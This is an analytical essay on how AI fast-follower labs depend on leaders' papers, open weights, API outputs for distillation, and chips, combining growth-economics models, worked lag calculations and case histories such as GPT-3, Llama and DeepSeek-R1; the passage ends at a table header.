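# How AI fast followers depend on the leaders' openness and on imported chips

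## What a fast follower takes from the leader

A fast follower is a firm or country that waits for someone else to enter a new field, then quickly reproduces what works at lower cost. The term comes from business strategy, where Microsoft is a common example. In artificial intelligence (AI) it mostly refers to Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which release models some months behind those of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

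A fast follower draws on four inputs. It reads published research. It downloads open weights, the parameters of a finished model that its developer has released for anyone to run and modify. It pays to send questions to private models and keeps the answers, using an API, an interface that gives no access to the model itself. It does all its computing on advanced chips, the best of which come from American designers and a Taiwanese manufacturer. The leader or a government friendly to it has some power over each of these inputs. People disagree about how much of the follower's progress would survive if they used that power.

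### Why follow

In the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, the management scholar Marvin Lieberman explains that followers can free-ride on the research of earlier entrants, and that a firm which arrives just as the market settles on a "dominant design" avoids the costly experiments that came before it. Being first is an advantage under some conditions, such as when the pioneer can keep its technology proprietary or when customers find it expensive to switch. But a technological lead is hard to hold where progress is rapid, Lieberman adds, and AI is among the fastest-moving technologies.

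Imitation saves less than the word "copying" suggests. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* examines 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so their figures are the innovators' own estimates. Imitating roughly one product in seven cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that wasn't in any patent.

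Experiments account for most of what AI developers spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. A follower that knew exactly which ideas worked could in principle skip much of the rest, but real followers don't seem to come close to that. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their costs when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with a follower skipping experiments, but much of it depends on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. Without those models, MiniMax's share is close to OpenAI's, though excluding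 them this way somewhat overstates the drop.

Waiting alone also saves money. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the most capable models need ever more computing power, while any fixed level of ability needs less over time.

Whether a late start has any other disadvantage depends on how much being first matters. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. A model several months old is often good enough for those uses. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post of November 2025, describes a Chinese plan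 to spend about ten years catching up in chip production, tolerate models one or two years behind in the meantime, and win on robots, drones and other applications. According to the post, this makes sense only to people who don't expect superintelligence, because a two-year delay would matter enormously if the leader's models reached it first. The post's account of Chinese thinking comes mostly from private conversations, so it deserves some caution.

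Chan notes, however, that the labs DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* cites a July memo in which Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), recommitted the company to that goal. These companies seem to follow the leaders less by choice than because they have too few chips and too little capital.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, distinguishes two views of an early lead in AGI. On the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as leads in earlier technologies did, so fast following is a sensible plan. On the second, the lead feeds on itself and rivals never catch up, which would make fast following disastrous. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* instead challenges people who want to race, asking exactly what they would do with a year or two of AGI before their rivals imitated it.

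### Lag and gap

People in this debate use "gap" for two quantities that can move in opposite directions. The lag is a length of time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on limits to AI development, defines it as the time since the leader was at the follower's current capability. The gap is a difference in score on the same day. Write $L(t)$ for the leader's score at time $t$ and $F(t)$ for the follower's. The lag $\ell$ and the gap $g$ are then

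$$L(t-\ell)=F(t), \qquad g = L(t)-F(t).$$

If the leader improves at a steady rate $v$, the gap in scores is $g = v\ell$, where $\ell$ is the follower's lag in time. Suppose the leader gains two points a month on some test and the follower is six months behind. The gap is then 12 points. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows to 24 points, so the follower has fallen further behind in points but not in time. On a test that the leader has nearly maxed out, the gap shrinks toward zero even if the lag stays the same. The "1-2 year gap" described in Astral Codex Ten is a lag.

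Outsiders usually measure the lag from a model's release, but a lab may have finished the model well before then. The lag behind what the leader has in-house is longer.

### How developers build a model, and where the inputs enter

A large language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes these stages and what a rival can extract at each. CNAS wants Washington to crack down on such extraction, which may bias its estimate of the benefits, but its description of the mechanics is standard.

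In pre-training, the first stage, the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. Papers matter a great deal here because they describe the design of the network and how performance grows with model size and data. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed at Google. A stronger model can also help by writing extra training text or filtering errors and duplicates out of text the follower already has.

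Open weights let a follower skip this stage by downloading a model that someone else has pre-trained and building on it. This is common. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Followers also depend less on American companies for open weights than they once did. Llama, from the American company Meta, used to be the standard starting point, but Chan reports that Qwen has overtaken it. A Chinese lab that wants open weights can now often get them from another Chinese lab.

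The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good solutions to problems. Human experts can write these solutions, but they are slow and expensive. A follower can instead pay to generate them with a stronger model through an API, in whatever number and on whatever subjects it chooses. Training on that model's solutions is the most direct way for a leader's outputs to enter a follower's model.

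In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems, a checker decides which attempts succeeded, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. A very simple checker can be enough for arithmetic. But CNAS points out that the checker must be very capable to judge whether a model has correctly translated a whole body of software into another programming language, and a follower can use the leader's model as that checker. The follower's model still needs practice of its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) follows the researcher Nathan Lambert in arguing that broad reasoning ability typically requires a model to learn from its own attempts on a large scale. A follower therefore has to build the practice problems and pay for the attempts.

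The last stage is serving, which means running the finished model for users, and papers on efficiency help with this. Chan describes Chinese labs getting more out of their chips by using designs that activate only part of the network for each token and by storing weights at lower numerical precision.

Chips are the only input used in every stage and in the experiments beforehand. A company short of them has to choose between trying ideas, training a bigger model and serving more customers. The other inputs partly substitute for chips. Writing millions of worked solutions takes a lot of computing, but when the leader's model writes them, that computing runs on the leader's chips. Open weights come from a pre-training run that somebody else paid for. So a follower that loses API access or open weights will need more computing power of its own to keep its current position.

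### Two forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for doing so. The practice is controversial when followers distil a rival's model without permission, as Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of doing in 2026.

In the first form the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Take a question $q$ and a response $r$, and let $r^{(<t)}$ stand for the part of the response before token $t$. At each position the teacher $\mathcal{T}$ and the student $\mathcal{S}$ both assign a probability to every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. Training reduces the mismatch between them:

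$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\sum_{v\in V} P_{\mathcal{T}}(v\mid q,r^{(<t)})\,\log\frac{P_{\mathcal{T}}(v\mid q,r^{(<t)})}{P_{\mathcal{S}}(v\mid q,r^{(<t)})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Practical methods such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) first smooth both distributions and add a term for the correct token.

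The other form uses only what the teacher wrote. The follower sends $n$ questions, collects the responses, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{S};D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_{\mathcal{S}}\big(r_i^{(t)}\mid q_i,\,r_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

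Here $D$ is the collected set of pairs, $q_i$ is the $i$-th question, $r_i$ is the teacher's response to it, $|r_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response, and $r_i^{(t)}$ is its $t$-th token. $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the response so far. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student gives it probability 1, about 0.69 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, so the student learns to write more like the teacher.

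Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's written answers is similar to training it to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that at some point the teacher gives "because" a probability of 70% and "since" 25%. A single written answer records only the word that was picked, while the full distribution also shows how likely the other word was. But if the teacher answers many times, "since" will turn up about a quarter of the time, and the fine-tuning loss, averaged over those answers, leads to the same student as the matching loss. So a provider that withholds probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

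That holds only if the follower sees the entire response. Ma and colleagues describe a reasoning model's response as a series of working steps followed by an answer. Many providers hide the steps, so the follower's model can learn only from the answers, however many the follower buys.

An API normally permits training only on text, because the provider decides what its servers return. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models like GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 return only text. Matching the teacher's probabilities token by token also requires teacher and student to share a vocabulary, according to Ishmam and Marino (2026) in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*. They add that a student that copies the teacher's finished work practises only in situations the teacher reached, so a small error of its own puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more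 errors. One remedy is to have the teacher score the student's own attempts token by token, but that also requires the teacher's probabilities.

Open weights avoid these problems because anyone who runs the model can read every output probability and the internal activations. A follower can therefore use an open model as a teacher as well as a starting point for its own model.

Epoch AI objects that "distillation", as originally defined, covers only matching distributions. But *KDFP* (2026) traces the technique to 2006 work that trained student models on synthetic data from a teacher model, and dates distribution matching to 2015, so the looser usage is arguably older.

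### Who can close each input

| Input | Who can close it | How quickly | Can they withdraw what the follower already has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | The lab that did the work | At once, for anything not yet published | No |
| Open weights | The model's developer, often another Chinese lab | From the next release | No; downloaded copies keep working |
| API outputs | The company serving the model, or its government | Within a day for a known account | No; saved answers remain usable |
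| Chips the follower owns | Governments of the countries that design and make them | New sales stop when a rule takes effect; stockpiles and smuggling soften it | No; the chips run until they wear out |
| Chips the follower rents abroad | The data centre's owner or its government | Days, once someone identifies the customer | The computing stops, but finished models remain |

Some of this closing has already happened. Chan says American companies have pulled back from sharing their most advanced research, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Companies can also change their minds about open releases. Epoch AI recounts how Meta's chief executive championed them in 2024 before the company backed away, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. API access can end fastest. Rhodium Group describes how Anthropic suspended its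 model Fable 5 for every user days after launch, when a newly found way around its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown.

Cutting off access stops new supply but leaves the follower with what it already has, except for rented computing. These resources become outdated at different rates. A good training method can stay useful for years, while answers saved from last year's model reflect only that model's ability, and chips fall behind with each new generation.

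A follower also learns that a thing can be done, which fits none of the rows. Denain and Wu list this among the ways a lagging company saves on experiments, since it can concentrate on a goal it knows is reachable. After OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, several other labs had their own within months, although OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked. A leader can withhold that kind of knowledge only by keeping the model secret, which also means not selling it.

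## What economic and growth models predict when access closes

Economists studied technological followers long before language models existed, but those followers were countries. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, accepted that Germany had industrialised broadly as England had, but argued that starting late tends to make a country industrialise differently. A late starter can adopt a large backlog of proven inventions, so its industry can grow faster than the pioneer's did. It may also need to raise capital through institutions that the pioneer managed without, such as large investment banks or state programmes.

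Gerschenkron's argument implies that secrecy would affect close followers sooner than distant ones, though he wasn't writing about secrecy. If the leader stopped sharing, a country with fifty years of unused inventions to adopt would hardly be affected at first, while a lab six months behind would be affected soon because it has only about six months of unused methods.

### Copying gets more expensive near the frontier

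In the growth model of *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995), discoveries in the leading economies drive the world's long-run growth, and followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range". The cost of copying tends to rise as followers catch up, partly because they copy the easy things first. A follower far behind therefore grows quickly, then slows as it approaches the leader.

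Secrecy in effect raises the cost of copying, however far the follower is behind the leader. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that copying costs nothing at the start and rises in a straight line to 125% of the cost of inventing once the follower has copied everything. Copying is then cheaper than inventing until the follower has 80% of the leader's technology. If secrecy raises the cost of every copy by half, that threshold falls to about 53%, and the follower has to reinvent the rest of the leader's technology at full cost. Closing access could also speed up the leader, since Barro and Sala-i-Martin find that weak intellectual property rights leave leaders with too little incentive to invent.

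Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, ask where a follower ends up in the long run. Their model has many firms, each deciding how much to spend on adopting technology, but a simpler equation shows the main mechanism. Let $A$ be the follower's level of technology and $A^*$ the frontier's, which grows at rate $g$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\sigma\,(A^{*}-A)+\lambda A$$

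Here $\sigma$ is the speed at which the follower absorbs what it lacks, and $\lambda$, which is smaller than $g$, is the rate at which it improves by itself. The further behind it falls, the more there is to absorb and the faster it grows. It eventually settles at a constant share of the frontier,

$$\frac{A}{A^{*}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+g-\lambda},$$

and from then on grows exactly as fast as the leader.

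If $g$ is 10% a year, $\lambda$ is 4% and $\sigma$ is 12%, again only for illustration, the follower settles at two thirds of the leader's level. If the leader shares less, so that $\sigma$ halves, the follower drops to one half but still ends up growing at 10% a year. If sharing stops completely, so that $\sigma$ is zero, the follower grows at 4% and its share of the frontier shrinks by about 6% a year for as long as the closure lasts. The follower therefore keeps falling further behind only if closure is complete. A leader that still sells its models has probably closed only partially.

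Weak education, poor management and scarce credit also slow absorption in this framework. So does what economists call "inappropriate technology", meaning frontier techniques that don't suit the follower's circumstances. For example, a training method designed for a hundred thousand of the newest chips might not suit a lab that has a few thousand older ones.

### Absorptive capacity

How fast a follower absorbs outside knowledge depends partly on its own work. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that it comes mostly from what the firm already knows, so research has two products: new results, and the ability to understand other people's results. In symbols, their model comes to roughly this:

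$$K = R + \gamma(R)\,(\theta S + T)$$

$K$ is the firm's new knowledge, $R$ is its own research, and $S$ is its rivals' research. $\theta$ is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities. Absorptive capacity, $\gamma$, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the firm's own research. A firm that does no research can't absorb much, even if its rivals publish openly.

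When leaders become less open, $\theta$ falls. A follower loses $\gamma$ times the knowledge that no longer leaks, so the most capable followers lose the most at first. They are also best placed to recover, because they still have their own research and the universities. Cohen and Levinthal also cite psychological work suggesting that the ability to learn is much like the ability to create.

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a follower that loses access could do less research of its own. Part of the reason to do research is to be able to use what others let slip, and that reason weakens when less leaks out. Cohen and Levinthal tested their ideas on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, with spending data from 1975 to 1977. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, firms spent a larger share of sales on research where more knowledge spilled over between rivals. They don't regard this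 as a direct test, and these manufacturers were very different from AI labs. Losing access may also push a follower to do more research, because knowledge that nobody has written down clearly is harder to absorb, which makes a firm's own research matter more. The theory doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to judge new developments, and so never see a reason to return. They call this "lockout". Hiring doesn't easily fix it, because much of the relevant knowledge is specific to the firm and new technical staff take a long time to fit in. If a chip shortage forced an AI lab to give up large-scale experiments, the lab could gradually lose the ability to use the leader's papers too.

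### Cheaper training helps the leader too

A growth model treats technology as one quantity. In AI, researchers can separate the amount of computing from the efficiency with which a lab uses it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ spent on training:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

The inner function $f_h$ turns dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function $f_a$ turns those operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Training a program to classify images in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

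These improvements make any given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let any given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect. The same advance that lets a follower match last year's best model lets the leader, with its bigger budget, build a better one this year. The leader therefore stays ahead and keeps discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

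There are exceptions. Followers catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because the leader can't improve any further. A tiny lead can be worth a great deal when customers only care who is best, as in algorithmic trading.

The basic model assumes that everyone gets each efficiency improvement and that nobody's budget grows. When Pilz and colleagues drop either assumption, the leader gains. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others have. They have also stopped publishing details of their models. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders don't publish, new methods still spread, but more slowly, through leaks, staff who change jobs and rivals who find the same thing independently.

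### Drawing level with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI asks in *Keeping up with the GPTs* whether clever use of chips could make up for having far fewer of them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Such a technique would help the followers close that gap only if they gained more from it than the leader did.

The follower could try to invent better methods. Scarcity encourages this, and DeepSeek has produced well-regarded methods, including a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Leaders may be more cautious, because a failed experiment in an enormous training run wastes so much money, but they can afford more large experiments and higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI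 points out that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. This is at best weak evidence that more computing leads to better methods, since Epoch AI concedes that some of those ideas may not have required much computing to find.

A follower could also copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with only an outline of its design. Epoch AI still doubts that copying could close a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. Leaders also learn from followers, especially easily from those that publish their weights.

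Distillation looks most promising, because the follower gains from the leader's computing and the leader gets little in return. The evidence is patchy, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Savings can be far larger for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics.

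Its conclusion that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't match the leaders at the frontier seems right. But a fast follower only needs to reach the leaders' capabilities soon enough, and whether it can depends on time as well as on the ratio of chips.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative inputs converts the compute gap into a delay. The follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and its compute triples every year. Better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability to a sixth of the previous year's amount. In the first case, the follower learns every method as soon as the leader does.

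Multiply compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get effective compute, and let the leader reach some level of ability at time zero with effective compute of 1. The follower then has 0.1, which grows by a factor of $3 \times 6 = 18$ a year. It reaches the same level when $0.1 \times 18^{t} = 1$:

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 18} \approx 0.80 \text{ years} \approx 9.6 \text{ months}$$

Now suppose the follower learns each method $d$ years late. Its algorithms at time $t$ are those the leader had at $t-d$, so

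$$0.1 \times 3^{t} \times 6^{\,t-d} = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 10 + d\,\ln 6}{\ln 18}$$

Each extra month that methods stay secret adds $\ln 6/\ln 18$, or about 0.62 months, to the follower's lag. The increase is less than a full month because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. Halving the follower's chips adds $\ln 2/\ln 18$ years, or about 2.9 months, which is as much as keeping methods secret for about four and a half months.

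The same formula can account for Epoch AI's point about training time. If a follower learns what went into a model only at its release, three months after the leader began training it, then $d$ is three months and the lag grows by 1.9 months. Distillation acts like extra chips, so if it cut the follower's need for compute by a factor of three, the lag would be 5.0 months. Losing access to the leader's outputs would bring the lag back to 9.6 months.

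How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, about a 1.7-fold gain per year. For language models, an often-cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is a 2.83-fold gain per year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at around that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold per year.

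The sixfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale and separates gains due to more compute from gains due to better software. The full paper also includes a rougher check that looks directly at models trained with similar amounts of compute. Their yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4, so no single rate is very reliable.

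Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American AI safety nonprofit, compares each new level of ability with the later model that matched it using the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed fell by 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on its LessWrong version objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. That is a good objection if the aim is to measure progress in the best algorithms, but it matters less to a follower, who benefits as much from a leader's inefficiency as from a good idea. The higher figures may also include savings from distillation, since a student model's training compute leaves out the compute used for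 its teacher.

The table repeats the calculation for several of these rates, with the follower's compute still starting at a tenth of the leader's and tripling each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Lag (months) | Added by each month's delay in learning methods (months) | Added by halving the follower's chips (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 times | 12.9 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 6 times | 9.6 | 0.62 | 2.9 |
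| 16 times | 7.1 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 60 times | 5.3 | 0.79 | 1.6 |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens followers' lag, makes secrecy hurt them more, and makes losing chips hurt them less. So people may disagree about whether to guard methods or chips because they assume different rates of algorithmic progress.

All of this concerns one fixed level of ability. If the leader's compute also triples every year, each new level still takes the follower 9.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If the leader's compute grew at that rate while the follower's only tripled, the lag would grow by about 2.1 months every year, even if the leader published everything.

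### Where the example could fail

The formula allows better algorithms to replace chips without limit. In practice, some minimum amount of compute may be necessary, for example because a model must have a certain size to hold enough knowledge. Suppose no method can reach the level with less than half the compute the leader used. The follower then has to wait until its compute grows fivefold, which takes $\ln 5/\ln 3$ years, or 17.6 months. Secrecy lasting up to about 13 months adds no delay, because the follower would be waiting for chips anyway. Halving its chips adds 7.6 months.

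Some methods may also be impossible to replace with any affordable amount of computing. The technique behind reasoning models might be one, at least for hard mathematics. A follower that already had enough chips would then be delayed a full month for every month the leader kept the method secret.

The example also assumes that a method helps a small lab as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They find that the measured gains depend strongly on how much compute a developer uses, and suggest that most of what others have counted as algorithmic progress may be due to growing compute more than to a long series of inventions. The clearest case is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on this work, notes that the Transformer's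 advantage keeps growing as models scale up.

If that holds generally, the follower starts more than ten times behind, because the methods both labs already have help it less, and it also gains less from each new one. If the starting gap is twentyfold in effective compute and algorithms improve only fourfold a year at the follower's scale, the lag becomes $\ln 20/\ln 12$ years, about 14.5 months. Cutting off chips would then do extra damage, because a follower stuck at small scale would gain less from every paper it read. Methods that labs like DeepSeek design for limited compute could be an exception.

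Finally, the formula leaves out the follower's own discoveries, which matter most if the leader closes up for good. If the follower knows everything the leader knows at time zero, but learns nothing from it afterward and discovers nothing itself, it has only its growing stock of chips and needs $\ln 10/\ln 3$ years, about 25 months, to reach the level. If its own researchers double the efficiency of its algorithms each year, it needs 15.4 months, and if they triple it, 12.6 months. Even at the threefold rate, the follower falls further behind, as in the growth model with no sharing, because the leader's algorithms improve sixfold a year. Its lag grows by about 3.8 months for every further year of secrecy. If the follower's researchers also improved algorithms sixfold a year, secrecy would not slow it down.

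Few followers could choose that rate freely, because experiments run on chips too. A government that cut off the supply would probably slow the follower's discoveries as well as its training runs, and the 2.9 months in the example don't account for slower discoveries. AI that speeds up AI research would strengthen the effect. Epoch AI expects the labs with the most compute to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

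## Case histories of copying from papers and open weights

Some followers had the leader's paper but not the model weights, some had both, and the labs that tried to match OpenAI's first reasoning model had neither.

### GPT-3: a paper without weights

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper giving the design and training settings of its 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3. It did not release the weights, but offered access through an API. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces what other labs did next. Its author, Ben Cottier, spent about 500 hours on the project in 2022 and consulted around 30 experts.

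Google's London lab, DeepMind, trained a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. Meta was the first lab to reproduce GPT-3 deliberately. Its OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3 and scored about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. Tsinghua University and Zhipu announced a Chinese counterpart, GLM-130B, in August 2022, and Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters.

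All of these labs had the same paper, so openness can't explain why Meta took more than three times as long as DeepMind. DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, it lacked the knowledge of how useful such a model would be and how predictably bigger models improve. DeepMind had also started building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, so a lab starting from nothing would have needed more than seven months. Google's other main AI lab had the resources too, but took about 18 months, apparently because it was less interested in scale.

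For everyone else, computing power was the main obstacle, followed by skilled staff. The two are partly interchangeable. Cottier estimates that a lab with $2 million to spend on computing would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With $10 million, about four people with two years' combined experience could have managed, because the budget would have covered more failed attempts.

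Waiting made it much cheaper to train a model like GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Most of the saving probably came from better hardware, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. With experiments and failed attempts included, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million. By these estimates, Meta spent about 12% as much as OpenAI, compared with the 65% that Mansfield found for the average imitation. But the totals assume a ratio of experiments to final runs, so they don't show whether Meta needed fewer experiments.

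The details in the paper helped only modestly. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's training settings reduces the computing a follower needs by about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. Copying those settings saved EleutherAI roughly a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. These figures are guesses, but the time differences are all small compared with 23 months.

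Followers also used software, datasets and smaller models that other labs released in the meantime. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which each release makes the closed model a little easier to reproduce, even if the model's developer releases nothing more.

### Llama: a design, or a finished model

Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked them online about a week later. In July it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Followers could now copy the design, the weights or both.

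The Chinese start-up 01.AI copied the design of Meta's Llama for its Yi-34B model, released in November 2023. Yi-34B beat the largest Llama 2 model on several standard tests at half the size. Outside developers soon noticed that it had the same architecture as Llama, with two components renamed. 01.AI agreed to restore the original names and said it had trained the weights from scratch on about three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. The first Qwen and DeepSeek models also largely follow Llama's design, according to their technical reports.

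A follower that borrows a design must still pay for pre-training. Llama's design was itself mostly a combination of features that other labs had already published. For 01.AI, its practical advantage was probably compatibility, because software for running and fine-tuning Llama also worked on Yi with few changes. Yi's scores depended on 01.AI's own data and engineering, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict.

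Copying open weights saves a follower far more computing than copying methods from papers. Meta used about 1.7 million hours of chip time to pre-train the largest Llama 2 model, and anyone could then download the result. DeepSeek made the small versions of its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 examples. It built the full R1 on its own V3 model, although Luong lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama. A follower that relies on downloads is limited to what others choose to release, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their flagship models private.

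### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering and did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and with longer reasoning. It published a few complete examples of the reasoning but otherwise showed users only summaries, partly for competitive reasons. It didn't publish the training method.

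DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, with open weights and a detailed paper. On a 2024 American competition mathematics exam, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. (Whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs is in dispute.)

The central method is surprisingly simple. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

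$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the developer needs many problems that the model solves only some of the time. Older methods also trained a second model to predict how good an answer would be. Comparing answers within a group makes this unnecessary.

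DeepSeek first applied this to V3 without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same exam, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the best of the model's own answers and other material, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The paper also describes failed attempts to search through a tree of possible steps and to train a model to grade each step. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on similar methods. OpenAI's silence probably led its followers to waste some experiments, but it evidently didn't delay them by many months.

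R1 took DeepSeek anywhere from ten weeks to more than fourteen months, depending on which start and end dates one uses. DeepSeek published the group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1, and previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1's preview. But press reports had described an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, and OpenAI had surely reached some of the results internally before it released anything.

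Researchers copied the method in R1's own paper even faster. Within days, a team led by Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, spent about $30 using it to teach a small model to solve number puzzles. The skill was very narrow, but the result shows how little is left to discover once someone publishes a simple method.

### What these episodes have in common

The table adds GPT-4, whose method OpenAI also kept secret. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model that Meta presented as competitive with the best closed ones.

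| Leader's model | Follower's model | Paper with the method | Weights | Outputs | Months to match |
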